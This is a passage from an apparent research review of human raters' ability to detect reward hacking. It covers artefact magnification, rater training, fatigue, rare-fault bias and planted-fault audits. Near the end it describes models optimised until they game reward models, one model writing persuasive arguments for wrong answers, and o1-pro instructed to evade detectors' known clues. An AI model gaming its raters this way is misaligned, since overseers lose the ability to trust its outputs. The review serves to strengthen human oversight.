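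In *JPEG AIC2026*, Jenadeleh, Sneyers and colleagues (2026) built a much larger collection of test images for future human studies. They compressed 70 source images with various codecs to produce 9,618 versions, with up to 20 levels of damage for each source and codec. They found that 36 automatic measures disagreed more as the differences between levels became smaller, especially on images from neural codecs. The levels are not yet human ground truth. They were set with ColorVideoVDP, so some faults from neural codecs may be more visible than their labels suggest.

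### The missing reference

All of these tests rely on a clean source. The amplification formula subtracts the source from the compressed image, and the flicker shows raters where the two differ. But a generated picture of a dog on a beach has no correct original to compare it with, and neither does a chatbot's answer to an open question.

*Subjective Annotation for a Frame Interpolation Benchmark using Artefact Amplification* (Men, Hosu et al., 2020) tested programs that create a missing video frame from the frames around it. In a first study, raters chose the better-looking of two created frames without seeing the real one, and they sometimes preferred the less accurate frame because it was smoother. In a second study, the researchers showed raters the real frame, magnified the errors and asked which created frame was closer to the real one. In one example, the smoother frame won in the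 first study but lost in the second. A reward model trained on the first set of votes might have learned to reward blur.

The second study changed the question, the reference and the magnification at once, so their separate effects are unknown. It does show that boosting can work on computer-generated images when the researchers have held back the right answer. Developers could test an image generator in a similar way, for example by hiding part of a photograph and asking the model to restore it. This would work best where there is only one reasonable way to fill the gap.

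The reference does not always have to be perfect. In another of their 2021 experiments, Men and colleagues compared motion-blurred images with a third blurred version instead of the sharp original. One boosted response still improved precision as much as 25 to 33 ordinary ones. They warn that this works only if the images differ along a single scale from less to more damaged. Two images with different but equally bad faults would flicker strongly against each other, even though neither is worse.

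This warning applies to the most obvious substitute, the picture that the original model, before reward training, makes from the same prompt. Ban and colleagues' automatic detector already uses such a picture to check for excessive realism. But flicker would draw human raters' attention to every change, including improvements. If the dog has moved slightly to the left, its whole outline will flicker, and raters may miss a sixth toe. Starting both models from the same random noise could keep the pictures more alike, but the compression experiments did not test this kind of reference.

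Image editing is a more promising case. If a user asks a model to change only the words on a shop sign, the user's photograph is a true source for everything outside the sign. Boosting could then reveal small, unrequested changes to people's faces. The compression experiments did not test this use either, but it meets their main requirement of having a true source.

For text, the nearest equivalent is to highlight the words that differ between two versions. This seems practical when a model has revised a document or a program, because most of the text should stay the same. But if two chatbots answer a question in different words, nearly everything will be highlighted. The number of changed words is also a poor guide to how serious a fault is. Adding "not" to a contract can reverse its meaning, and a completely rewritten paragraph may mean the same as before.

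Song and colleagues' translators were more consistent when they saw two translations side by side. This is encouraging, but it supports showing texts together, not highlighting their differences. Raters who see only highlighted changes might also overlook an error that both versions share.

### Whether a magnified fault matters

Magnification could also lead developers to spend time on faults that no user would notice. Converting the measurement back to the fault's normal size partly solves this. If a fault measures 1 JND when magnified by a factor of two, its normal size is 0.5 JND, and people comparing the unmagnified output with a sound version would choose the sound one about 63% of the time. The developer can then decide whether a fault of that size is worth fixing.

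For compressed images, this conversion seems reliable. In the 2024 study, the results of ordinary comparisons generally fell within the confidence intervals of the rescaled ones. Men, Hosu and colleagues ran a smaller test on a series of JPEG images whose true order was known. Magnification raised the correlation between raters' ranking and the true order from 0.89 to 0.99.

But a developer can't assume that the factor of two applies to other faults. In Men and colleagues' 2021 experiments, zoom and flicker stretched a 3 JND range to 7 JND for images with slightly displaced pixels, but only to 5.5 JND for images with smeared colours. Testolina and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each combination of source image and codec. To measure warped hands, a developer would need ordinary comparisons of warped hands. Mohammadi, Jenadeleh and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation of Objective Image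 Quality Metrics for High-Fidelity Image Compression*, also warn that any visibility threshold holds only for the test's viewing conditions.

Zooming can also hide faults, because cropping an image to half its width and height removes three quarters of it. Compression usually damages much of a picture, so a crop may be representative. But a generated image may have a single fault, such as an extra finger in one corner, which a crop could miss. Raters would have to inspect several crops to cover the whole image.

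Even an accurate rescaling measures only how visible a fault is, not how much it matters. Neural codecs sometimes invent plausible details, and an invented detail in a medical scan could be dangerous because nobody notices it, while a slight change in the colour of the sky might be easy to see but harmless. A faint fault may also be worth watching if it grows with further training. Developers could check for growth by measuring the same fault at several stages of training, before ordinary raters can see it.

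## Experiments on rater training, expertise and viewing conditions

Developers can try to make raters better at seeing faults by training them, choosing experienced people or improving their working conditions. Most experiments on these methods ask people to tell AI-generated text or images from human-made ones. This task has a known right answer, so researchers can measure accuracy as well as agreement. Looking for reward hacks is a different task, because the hacked and sound outputs usually both come from an AI model. The results are therefore better evidence of how much training and conditions matter than of how many hacks raters would catch.

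### Short lessons and long practice

Early results with text were discouraging. In *All That's 'Human' Is Not Gold* (Clark, August and colleagues, 2021), 780 Mechanical Turk workers each read five texts and judged whether a person or a machine wrote them. The texts were short stories, news articles and recipes. Raters were right 57.9% of the time when the machine was GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019. With its successor, GPT-3, they were right 49.9% of the time, no better than guessing.

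The researchers then gave 1,170 new raters one of three short lessons before they judged GPT-3's texts. Accuracy was 52% for raters who read instructions about useful and misleading clues, 55% for those who practised on three texts with the answers explained, and 53% for those who practised on three pairs. Only practice on single texts significantly improved accuracy, and the improvement was too small to detect within any one kind of text.

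Some of this improvement came from a change in bias, as raters became more willing to call texts machine-written. Untrained raters had called nearly two thirds of all texts human. Averaged over the three kinds of text, practice on single examples raised the share of machine texts that raters caught from 36% to 50%, but it also raised false alarms on human texts from about 35% to 39%. d′ rose from about zero to 0.27. Raters' confidence grew faster than their skill, and the share of "definitely" answers rose from 50% to 65%.

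Agreement between raters never exceeded 0.11, where 0 is chance. It was highest among raters who read the instructions before judging stories, and they were right only half the time.

Four years later, some people could identify articles by much stronger models almost without error. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, paid people to read articles, half of them written by AI, and to explain each verdict in a paragraph. Four people who did not use language models for writing identified 57% of the articles by GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, and mislabeled about 52% of the human articles as AI-written. Five people who often used language models for writing identified 93% and mislabeled about 4%. Across 300 articles by humans and several models, the majority vote of these five was wrong on only one article.

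Russell and colleagues gave the five experts no training or feedback, but selected them for skill. One came from a small pilot study. The others came from ten people the researchers tested, all of whom often used language models and had experience editing their output. Five of the ten failed a short test on difficult articles, and another scored below 90% on a set of 60, so frequent use did not guarantee skill. The scores on those 60 articles also overstate the experts' accuracy, because the researchers used them to choose the panel. The other 240 articles are a fairer test, and they include the only one the panel got wrong.

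The same problem affects research on airport security. *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals* points out that many European airports test applicants' visual abilities before hiring them, so professional screeners may do better than students because of selection, training or both. The cause hardly matters to a developer who only needs a good panel, but it matters a great deal to one who hopes to turn ordinary raters into experts.

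Telling people the right answer after every judgment seems to improve their accuracy more than a short lesson does. In *Humans can learn to detect AI-generated texts*, Milička, Marklová and colleagues (2025) showed 254 Czech speakers 17 pairs of passages, one passage in each pair written by a person and the other by GPT-4o. People who got feedback after each pair picked the human passage 65.1% of the time, compared with 55.4% for those who got none. Without feedback, people were least accurate, and worse than chance, when they felt most certain.

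Participants also said which passage was easier to read, and many seem to have taken ease of reading as a sign of a human author. Without feedback, the odds of a right answer were nearly eight times as high when the participant found the human passage more readable. With feedback, they were about three times as high. People who vote on AI answers might similarly mistake a readable answer for a correct one.

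Milička and colleagues found no link between accuracy and how often people used AI. This seems to contradict Russell and colleagues, but Milička's team asked about any use of AI, used passages of only about 100 words, and did not screen people for skill. *Is Human-Like Text Liked by Humans?* (2025) describes a 2024 study by Chein and colleagues that also found no benefit from time spent online. In that study, the best predictor was fluid intelligence, the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems.

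### Teaching people to spot generated images

Training has worked better with images. Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, gave 32 US government analysts a 30-minute lesson on the typical faults of generated images. Each analyst judged about 40 images before the lesson and 40 after it. Some began with set A and the rest with set B, so accuracy on the same images could be compared with and without training. On set A, accuracy was 72% without training and 78% with it. On set B, it was 68% without training and 73% with it. The gain was about 5.5 percentage points, and sensitivity (d′) rose by 0.36.

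Kamali and colleagues report a 9-point gain and attribute it mainly to fewer false alarms on real photographs. That figure comes from a statistical interaction between the order of the two sets and the session. In their design, the average effect of training cancels out of that interaction, which mostly reflects set A being easier. When each set is compared with itself, their published coefficients imply that analysts caught about 86% of generated images after the lesson, up from 78%, and correctly passed 67% of real ones, up from 64%. The lesson therefore helped mainly with generated images, and it did not make analysts more suspicious of real photographs.

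Before the lesson, analysts with no experience of digital forensics were right 63% of the time. Those with less than a year's experience scored 75%, and those with more than a year scored 74%. These figures are rough because each group had only about ten people, but they provide no evidence that experience beyond the first year adds much.

The content of training can matter more than whether raters receive any. In *From GAN-Based Models to GPT-5*, Guo, Jia and colleagues (2026) tested 524 people on faces from five image generators. Each person saw fakes from only one generator, mixed with real photographs. About half took a general course on the faults of all five generators, and the rest took a shorter course on the generator whose fakes they would see.

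For Stable Diffusion 3.5, an open-weight generator, the specific course raised accuracy on single images from 89% to 97%, while the general course lowered it from 88% to 81%. For images made through GPT-5, the specific course raised accuracy from 82% to 94%, and the general course left it at about 75%. People who took the general course had learned to look for faults that their generator rarely made, and they started to see those faults in real photographs. Raters who have just studied a long list of possible hacks may likewise reject more legitimate outputs, so a developer should measure false alarms as well as hacks caught.

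Five months later, 342 of the participants retook the test without another lesson, and Guo and colleagues found no significant loss of accuracy in any group. People also did about as well on new images from the same generator. By contrast, *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* reports that airport screeners need repeated training to keep their detection rates high. Their job covers many more kinds of object, which may explain the difference.

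### Faults that the training did not cover

All this training teaches raters about known faults. Optimisation favours whatever raters fail to penalise, so once they learn to reject one hack, optimising the model further may produce another. The best evidence on how well raters cope with unfamiliar faults comes from studies using X-ray images of luggage.

In *Visual Skills in Airport-Security Screening* (McCarley, Kramer and colleagues, 2004), 16 people searched images of cluttered bags for knives. One bag in five contained a knife, and people learned after each bag whether they had been right. Over four sessions with the same four knives, the share of knives they caught rose from 71% to 80%. In a fifth session with four new knives, it fell to 76%. A little under half the improvement therefore applied only to the knives people had practised on.

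Eye tracking showed that practice did not make people more likely to look at the knife, but did make them more likely to recognise it when they looked. Their success rate rose from 77% to 89%, then fell to 85% on the new knives. Asking raters to look more carefully may therefore achieve little if they do not know what a fault looks like. The new knives were also the same kind of object as the old ones. A new reward hack may have nothing in common with earlier ones, and then even less of the training would carry over.

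One way around this is to teach raters what normal looks like. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training*, Muhl-Richardson, Parker and colleagues (2021) divided 60 novices into three groups, which learned to name dangerous objects, safe objects, or some of each. Everyone then judged 168 bags, half of which contained a dangerous object that nobody had seen in training.

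The group that studied only safe objects did better than the one that studied only dangerous objects. To check that people were not just recognising particular items, the researchers separately analysed bags with at most one safe object from the training. On these bags, d′ was 1.34 for the safe-object group and 0.81 for the dangerous-object group. For unbiased raters judging equal numbers of safe and dangerous bags, these scores correspond to about 75% and 66% correct. The group that studied both kinds also did better than the one that studied only dangerous objects.

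Muhl-Richardson and colleagues also gave the groups different instructions, telling people who had studied safe objects to treat anything unfamiliar as dangerous and people who had studied dangerous objects to treat anything unfamiliar as safe. These instructions may account for some of the difference. Still, the approach would be easy to try on reward hacking. A developer could show raters many sound outputs from the original model and ask them to flag anything that looks unfamiliar. This should work best where sound outputs resemble one another, as with edits to a photograph or fixes to a program. Sound answers to open questions vary so much that many would look unfamiliar.

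Arthur Kramer, one of McCarley's co-authors, drew a different lesson from the knife experiment. Screeners have to "train relatively broadly" to improve across the board, the Illinois News Bureau quotes him as saying. Guo and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, since their general course led people to reject real photographs. Broad training probably helps people with new faults but makes them worse at judging familiar ones, though none of these experiments measured both effects on the same people.

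Work on detecting AI-written text shows more directly how experts can fail on something new. Russell and colleagues' third expert caught 93% of articles that GPT-4o had written and then paraphrased, but only 17% after the researchers switched to o1-pro, a newer OpenAI model. This expert had come to treat contractions and slang as signs of a human writer, and o1-pro used both. The second expert, who relied heavily on words typical of ChatGPT, wrongly labeled 30% of human-written articles as AI-generated in the round with articles by Claude, up from none in the first round.

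The majority vote hid these failures because the five experts relied on different clues. One noticed recurring names such as Emily and Sarah, a second checked whether quotations sounded natural, and a third followed the flow of the argument. If three of them had relied on informality, the panel would probably have failed too. Developers choosing a panel should therefore look at how members reach their verdicts as well as how often they are right.

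In their last experiment, Russell and colleagues asked the experts to list their clues, then instructed o1-pro to avoid everything on the list. The third expert now detected none of the AI articles, but the other four still detected between 87% and 100% of them, and the majority vote was right every time. The detection rate of GPTZero, a commercial detector, fell from 77% to 47%.

This is encouraging, because o1-pro had been told what its judges were looking for. But it wrote each article from written instructions, with no feedback on which articles had fooled anyone. A model in reinforcement learning gets that feedback many thousands of times through the reward model, so it can find weaknesses that the raters could not have listed because they are unaware of them.

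### One image or two

Guo and colleagues also tested whether people do better with a second image for comparison. Everyone judged some faces singly as real or fake, and picked the real face from some pairs. Before training, people were right more often with pairs for all five generators, although the difference was not significant for StyleGAN3.

Signal detection theory predicts this advantage for pairs even if the second image does not help people notice anything new. Raters choosing between paired images are right with probability Φ(d′/√2), the forced-choice formula given earlier, while an unbiased rater judging single images, half of them fake, is right with probability Φ(d′/2). The table applies these formulas to the results before training, with both training groups combined.

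| Generator | Correct, one image | Predicted for pairs | Correct, pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleGAN2 | 57% | 60% | 62% |
| StyleGAN3 | 65% | 71% | 67% |
| GRAM-HD | 72% | 79% | 79% |
| GPT-5 | 78% | 87% | 85% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 89% | 96% | 95% |

Showing images in pairs raised accuracy by about five points on average. The theory predicts about six, though its predictions are approximate because they treat everyone as equally able. People apparently gained little from the second image beyond knowing that one of the two had to be fake. Raters who compare AI outputs usually lack that knowledge.

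The two faces in each pair also belonged to different people, so raters had little to compare detail by detail. Song and colleagues' translators, by contrast, saw two translations of the same text, and they marked errors more consistently when the two were side by side. Showing outputs in pairs is likely to help most when they should match in nearly every detail. If two images match closely enough, alternating them in the same place, as the compression researchers do, would make the differences even easier to see.

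### Screens, laboratories and crowds

StyleGAN3 leaves tiny oval and diamond-shaped patterns in the skin of its faces. Guo and colleagues found them hard to see at normal size but obvious when enlarged. This may be why a second image helped so little with that generator, since people comparing two images still miss faults that are too small to see. The videos in the specific course told people to check the whole image and then zoom in on details, which may explain why the course raised accuracy on pairs from 67% to 89%.

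The ITU's rules on viewing distance address the same problem. Mohammadi and Ascenso, citing earlier work, write that changes in viewing conditions affect comparisons less than ratings. That makes sense for visible faults, because a dim screen darkens both images and may not change which looks better. But comparing two images doesn't help raters see a fault that is invisible at the size shown.

Comparisons between laboratory and crowd raters usually change several things at once. In *Knowing Your Annotator*, Barthet, Trivedi and colleagues (2023) had people watch videos of shooting games and turn a mouse wheel to record how engaging the play seemed from moment to moment. Ten were trained researchers and students who worked in the same room on the same equipment. The other ten were Mechanical Turk workers using their own equipment, chosen from 25 for their scores on two short tests. The trained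 group was still more reliable.

The design cannot show whether training or the room caused the difference. Barthet and colleagues also had no correct answers for engagement, so they compared each person with the median of the rest of the group. A group that shared a misunderstanding of the task would have scored well.

The two short tests may be more useful to developers than the comparison itself. People tracked the brightness of a green screen in one test and the pitch of a tone in the other, while the researchers controlled both. Results on these one-minute tests predicted with up to 80% accuracy whether someone would be reliable in the main task. The tests check a person's attention, senses and equipment together, so they should reveal a poor screen or missing headphones before the main task begins. For images, a developer could ask raters to find a mark as small as the smallest fault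 that matters. Raters who cannot find it should get a larger picture or a different task.

For larger faults, ordinary people at home may do as well as professionals. Kamali and colleagues' analysts were right about 72% of the time before training. In an earlier study, members of the public scored about 75% on the larger collection that most of the analysts' images came from, though the two groups did not see exactly the same images.

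Crowdsourced raters also did well enough in Testolina and colleagues' compression study after the researchers discarded nearly half the batches and magnified the faults. Without these steps, a developer who finds no difference in a crowdsourced test cannot tell whether the fault is harmless, the raters were careless or their screens were too small.

### Time, tools and records for text and code

The experiments on text paid raters for very different amounts of time. Clark and colleagues paid untrained raters $1.25 for five texts of just over 100 words each, based on a rate of about $10 an hour, which allows a minute and a half per text. Russell and colleagues paid $2 per article, or about $15 to $30 an hour, which implies four to eight minutes to read roughly 700 words and write an explanation. They asked for explanations partly to make sure raters read the articles, because workers in an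 earlier study had spent only a few seconds on long texts.

More time and longer texts may have helped the experts, but they were not enough by themselves. Russell and colleagues' non-experts read the same articles for the same pay and stayed close to chance. Milička and colleagues found no significant link between the time people spent on each pair and their accuracy, with or without feedback. Time may still matter, because people chose their own pace and probably spent longer on difficult pairs. Researchers would have to assign time limits at random to find out.

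Extra time also does little to help a rater who cannot check the facts. Russell and colleagues' experts relied on vocabulary, sentence structure and originality, which are visible on the page, and seldom on factual accuracy. For an invented court case that raters cannot look up, d′ is about zero, and this kind of training cannot raise it.

Raters may not use a tool well even when they have access to it. In Wen and colleagues' study, raters tested programs on only a few simple inputs. A developer should therefore record what raters do, such as which tests they run and which sources they open. It may also help to give raters difficult test cases instead of leaving them to invent their own.

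AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, so raters need the record of changed files and commands as well as the final answer. These records can run to thousands of lines, most of them harmless. Muhl-Richardson and colleagues' method might help, since raters who have studied many normal records may notice a strange command even if nobody has warned them about it.

None of the experiments described here gave tools, sources or action records to some raters and withheld them from others. A developer could run such a test using outputs with planted faults. Suppose raters wrongly approve 50% of legal answers with invented citations when they see only the answer, and 30% when they can also search a database. About 90 judgments of faulty answers in each group would detect that difference with 80% power, if the judgments were independent. Both groups should also judge sound answers, because raters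 given a database may distrust anything they cannot find in it.

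## Experiments on fatigue and on rare faults

Raters who find every planted fault in a short test may still miss many faults during ordinary work. They get tired over a long session. Their vigilance, or readiness to notice the unexpected, can also decline while they wait for a rare event. When faults are rare, even rested raters become more inclined to answer that nothing is wrong, which psychologists call the prevalence effect. A developer needs to know which of these is causing the misses, because a break may help a tired rater but does not change how rarely hacks occur.

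### Long sessions

Experimental results suggest that the ITU's half-hour limit on sessions is cautious. *The Impact of Test Duration on User Fatigue* (2012) describes three laboratory studies in which people rated the quality of audio, video and web services under different network conditions. The researchers measured fatigue with questionnaires, blink rates and heart recordings. After 90 minutes, participants showed signs of fatigue, but their ratings were still reliable.

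Ratings can still drift. *Effects of Test Duration in Subjective Listening Tests* reports that people's scores for computer-generated environmental sounds rose slightly but significantly towards the end of a long test. If raters of AI outputs become more generous in the same way, they will approve more faulty outputs late in a session. Shuffling the order stops this from favouring one model but does not reduce the number of false approvals. A forced choice between two outputs avoids the problem because the leniency applies equally to both.

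Neither result shows that tired raters are good at finding hacks. People can rate a sound or a video by paying attention to it, but checking a legal citation takes a deliberate search that a tired rater may skip.

There is also little evidence on how much breaks help. In *Subjective and Objective Quality Assessment of High Frame Rate Videos* (Madhusudana, Yu and colleagues, 2020), 85 students each rated 240 videos in two sessions of up to 40 minutes, at least 24 hours apart. When the researchers split the raters into two random groups, the groups' average scores correlated at 0.96. But every student had the long break, so we can't tell from this study whether it made a difference.

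### Tired or careless labelling of text

Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, had three students label the sentiment of 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. After a short training set, the students labelled seven batches of 500 tweets over about ten weeks. Their agreement fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last, where 0 is chance. The average run of identical labels lengthened from 1.4–1.5 to 1.7–1.9. Abdulmumin and colleagues took this as a sign that two of the students had begun to label with little thought.

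The longer runs are weak evidence of that, because a modest change in the mix of labels could account for some of the increase. The final dataset is 43% neutral, 42% negative and 15% positive, and tweets with this mix in random order would produce runs of about 1.6 identical labels on average.

The time between the students' judgments predicted agreement better. Agreement was 0.98 when all three labelled a tweet within the same minute and 0.65 when their labels were more than a day apart. But long gaps were most common in the later batches, when the students also had tests and deadlines, so the effect of the gaps cannot be separated from that of fatigue or pressure. The study involved only three people and a different task, so it is weak evidence of how fast preference raters tire. But it shows why developers should check agreement batch by batch, since most of the decline was not visible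 in the overall figure of 0.76.

None of the preference-labelling studies described here assigned raters to longer or shorter sessions. *Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) comes closest. Seven students compared 60 pairs of short stories within a week, answering six questions about each pair, or 360 in all, and the researchers logged how long each pair took. Agreement was only 0.07, which the researchers attributed mainly to differences in taste. Because the students worked independently through the week, the study cannot show how much tiredness contributed. A developer could measure the effect of tiredness by showing the same planted faults early in the session to some raters and late to others.

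### Waiting for something to happen

Most classic experiments on vigilance used brief signals, so anyone whose attention lapsed briefly lost the chance to respond. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* contrasts this with medical screening, where an image stays on the screen until the expert moves on. Most raters of AI outputs can also keep looking until they choose to move on. Vigilance matters more for people who watch an AI agent while it works, because a harmful command may scroll past in a second.

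FMLink's *Carnegie Mellon* (2013), a news report on research at that university, describes a simulation in which people monitored video from several surveillance cameras for two hours. When only two threats appeared, they missed about 45% of them. We can't tell from that figure alone whether they became less alert or did not expect a threat. Raters who can pause and replay a recording would at least have a second chance to notice a fault.

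### Missing what is rarely there

The prevalence effect occurs even when people can look for as long as they like. In 2005 the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues had people search images for a target and varied how many images contained one. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, a later study, describes their results and lists similar findings for driving hazards, baggage and medical images.

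Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don’t Find It Often, You Often Don’t Find It*, tested the effect on radiologists in a working clinic. Over nine months, they slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the clinic's normal screening work, which raised the share of cancers only from about 0.3% to 1%. No radiologist reported recognising an inserted case. Six of the 14 radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a laboratory, where half showed cancer.

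The smartphone game Airport Scanner offers evidence on even rarer targets. Players look for 78 kinds of forbidden item, 30 of which appear less than 0.15% of the time. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports how often players found them.

| Search task | Missed when targets were more common | Missed when targets were rare |
|---|---|---|
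| Laboratory images, Wolfe and colleagues | 7% (50% of images) | 30% (1% of images) |
| Mammograms, Evans and colleagues | 12% (50% of cases) | 30% (about 1% of cases) |
| Airport Scanner | 8% (items seen more than 1% of the time) | 73% (items seen less than 0.15% of the time) |

The game's results may exaggerate the effect, since players had less practice with the rarest items, which may also have been harder to recognise. But the effect could make hacks harder to detect, because even if 5% of a model's outputs contain some hack, each particular hack may be far rarer.

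The radiologists read the same mammograms in both settings, and most of the cancers they missed in the clinic were visible. Of the 15 they missed, all six laboratory readers found the same seven, and at least one found each of the other eight. False alarms were less common in the clinic (20% against 27%), but the difference was not significant.

In signal detection terms, the radiologists' criterion rose from −0.28 in the laboratory to 0.16 in the clinic, meaning they were less willing to report a cancer. Their sensitivity (d′) also fell, from about 1.8 to 1.4. That fall could be due to chance, since there were so few cases, or to other differences between the clinic and the laboratory.

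People miss more targets when targets are rare, mostly because their criterion shifts towards answering "nothing there". *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications and found an average shift of 1.8 standard deviations, while sensitivity did not change significantly. The true shift is probably smaller, because small studies tended to report larger effects, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the data needed to include them. Professionals and novices did not differ significantly, so hiring experts may not solve the problem.

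The shift was larger when people learned after every image whether they had been right. Caruso and colleagues suggest that people who are told again and again that nothing was there learn to expect nothing. Raters of AI outputs seldom get such feedback, so the effect on them may be weaker.

The bias may even reverse. Caruso and colleagues describe experiments in which people sorted items into categories without feedback. As items in one category became rarer, people widened the category to include items they would previously have left out. Raters who check a much improved model might likewise start calling harmless oddities hacks. A developer therefore can't predict the direction of the bias and needs to measure it.

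### Whether comparing removes the bias

A rater who must pick the worse of two outputs cannot answer "nothing there". A study by Taylor and colleagues suggests that removing this option helps. The prevalence effect disappeared when they asked people which item in a display most resembled the target, instead of whether the target was present. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, describe this result and a follow-up in which people first picked the most similar item and then decided whether it really was the target. The effect returned in the second decision.

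Raters can therefore use comparisons to rank outputs by how suspicious they look, and the rarity of faults may do little harm. But the bias can return when someone has to decide which outputs to reject.

### Twenty hacks in a thousand outputs

Suppose a model hacks in 2% of its outputs and raters check 1,000 outputs one at a time. They catch 70% of the hacks and wrongly flag 10% of the sound outputs.

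| | Flagged | Approved | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacked | 14 | 6 | 20 |
| Sound | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 112 | 888 | 1,000 |

Only one in eight flagged outputs is a hack. A developer who took every flag as correct would estimate the rate of hacking at 11.2%, more than five times the true rate of 2%. Overall accuracy is also a poor guide, because someone who approved every output would catch no hacks and still be right 98% of the time, while these raters are right 89.6% of the time.

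Now suppose that the rarity of hacks makes the raters more reluctant to flag anything. If their d′ stays at 1.8 and their false-alarm rate falls to 2%, they will flag about 28 outputs, of which eight are hacks. Each flag is more likely to be correct, but the raters miss 12 hacks instead of six. If an expert can review every flag, the first panel is more useful.

A developer who knows the raters' error rates can recover the true rate of hacking. If H is the share of hacks they catch and F the share of sound outputs they wrongly flag, then

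rate of hacking = (share flagged − F) / (H − F) = (0.112 − 0.10) / (0.70 − 0.10) = 2%.

When hacks are rare, the estimate is sensitive to small errors in F. If the developer believed that F was 9% instead of 10%, the same calculation would give 3.6%. It is therefore as important to check the raters on many outputs known to be sound as it is to check them on known hacks.

### Planted faults

Researchers have had little success countering the prevalence effect. Becker and colleagues list several failed attempts, including forcing people to wait before answering and showing them which parts of the display they had not looked at. Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies in 2007. The only one that worked was giving people short bursts of images in which targets were common and telling them after each image whether they had been right. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search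 performance* notes that this remedy also increased false alarms.

A period of frequent targets can improve detection even after targets become rare again. Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* describes a test in which airport screeners examined five sets of X-rays. Weapons were common only in the fourth set, but the screeners' improvement carried over to the fifth.

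Airports in many countries already project images of weapons into some X-rays of passengers' bags. Becker and colleagues tested this approach with a simpler task, in which students searched for a letter T among Ls. A T appeared in 10% of 250 ordinary displays, and the researchers mixed in 50 more that all contained one. With these added, the students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, with almost no false alarms.

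In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When researchers planted only one kind of target, students became better at finding that kind but not the other. Eye tracking in a third experiment showed that students looked first at items resembling the target planted more often, which helps explain the result. This seriously limits how much planted faults can help raters detect reward hacking. If a developer plants only images with garbled lettering, raters may look harder at the lettering and still overlook a sixth finger.

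A fourth experiment compared planted targets with and without feedback. Students found the more often planted target 78.9% of the time, up from 70.5%, and the gain did not depend significantly on feedback. Becker and colleagues conclude that planting works mainly by making targets seem more common. They still recommend feedback, because someone who misses a planted target would not otherwise know it was there.

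False alarms may have stayed rare only because a T is easy to tell from an L once someone looks at it, whereas reward hacks are often ambiguous. Suppose the developer in the previous example adds 100 planted hacks to the 1,000 outputs, so that 11% of what raters see is faulty. If the raters' d′ stays the same but they flag more readily and catch 80% of hacks, they will also wrongly flag about 17% of sound outputs. Among the original 1,000 outputs, they will catch two more hacks than before and raise about 66 more false alarms.

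Planting faults this often also inflates the measured catch rate. The developer would find that raters catch 80% of hacks, although they would catch only 70% in ordinary work. Planting faults rarely, as Evans and colleagues did, gives a more realistic figure but takes longer. Measuring a catch rate of 70% to within 10 percentage points takes about 80 planted hacks. At one per 100 outputs, raters would have to check about 8,000 outputs. A developer should therefore plant faults often to help raters catch hacks, but rarely when measuring how many they catch. In both cases, the developer should exclude the planted outputs from the model's results and the reward model's training data.

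### Second looks

Adding a second rater may be a better use of the same effort. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting known cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people read each scan. But Becker and colleagues cite conflicting results on whether double reading reduces the prevalence effect.

A second look helps most when misses are random. Wolfe and Choi (2025), in *Error-prone states in visual search*, write that people searching for a T among Ls reliably miss 5–10% of targets. They cite work showing that missing a target once usually doesn't make someone more likely to miss it when they see the same display again. If raters also missed hacks at random, and either rater's flag counted, two raters who each caught 70% of hacks would together catch 91%, or about 18 of the 20 in the example above. They would also wrongly flag 186 sound outputs, nearly twice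 as many as one rater would.

A developer can test whether misses are random by showing the same known hacks repeatedly to each rater and to different raters. If raters catch a hack on some occasions and miss it on others, more viewings will help. If no rater ever catches it, raters need a larger image, a database or training on that fault.

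## Experiments that test raters on optimised language models with known answers

A model trained to win approval produces the faults its raters tend to let through, and these may be harder to spot than faults somebody chose to plant. Researchers have therefore had people judge optimised language models' answers to questions whose right answers were already known.

### When human comparisons caught the problem

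The most encouraging result comes from the 2020 summary experiments described earlier, in which Stiennon and colleagues found from human votes that heavy optimisation had made the summaries worse.

Raters had little trouble because the heavily optimised model's summaries were obviously badly written. One post came from a tenant whose fridge had been broken for a month. The model's summary began "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair" and ended "pls halp". Other summaries used nearly the same odd phrases whatever the post was about, though they still gave the rough gist.

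Raters also did well on subtler differences. Stiennon and colleagues had people make small edits to improve summaries, then asked others to compare the versions. These raters preferred the edited version 84% of the time (a difference of about 1.5 JND), and the largest reward model tested scored it higher 83% of the time. But when the edit made the summary shorter, raters preferred it 76% of the time, while the reward model scored it higher only 63% of the time. Human comparisons could therefore expose the reward model's bias towards longer summaries.

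The conditions were favourable because the Reddit posts were short and raters could check a summary by reading the post. The researchers had also trained the raters closely and decided what counted as good themselves. These conditions don't hold when checking an answer takes more time or skill than the rater has.

### Three minutes for a story, ten for a program

Wen and colleagues tested raters in that harder situation. Their study, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025, used two tasks.

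In the reading task, a model received a question about a story and two possible answers, one correct and one tempting but wrong. It chose an answer and wrote an argument for it. Several people with no time limit had already established the correct answer. In the programming task, the model wrote a Python program to solve a problem. The program counted as correct only if it passed all the benchmark's tests for that problem, an average of 34 per problem.

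The researchers trained models for the reading task with two different rewards, one from a reward model fitted to people's judgments of arguments about such stories and the other from a general reward model fitted to Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human judgments of programs to fit a reward model, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests, imitating raters' habit of trying only a few simple inputs. This reward correlated with raters' verdicts at 0.59, nearly as closely as raters' verdicts correlated with one another.

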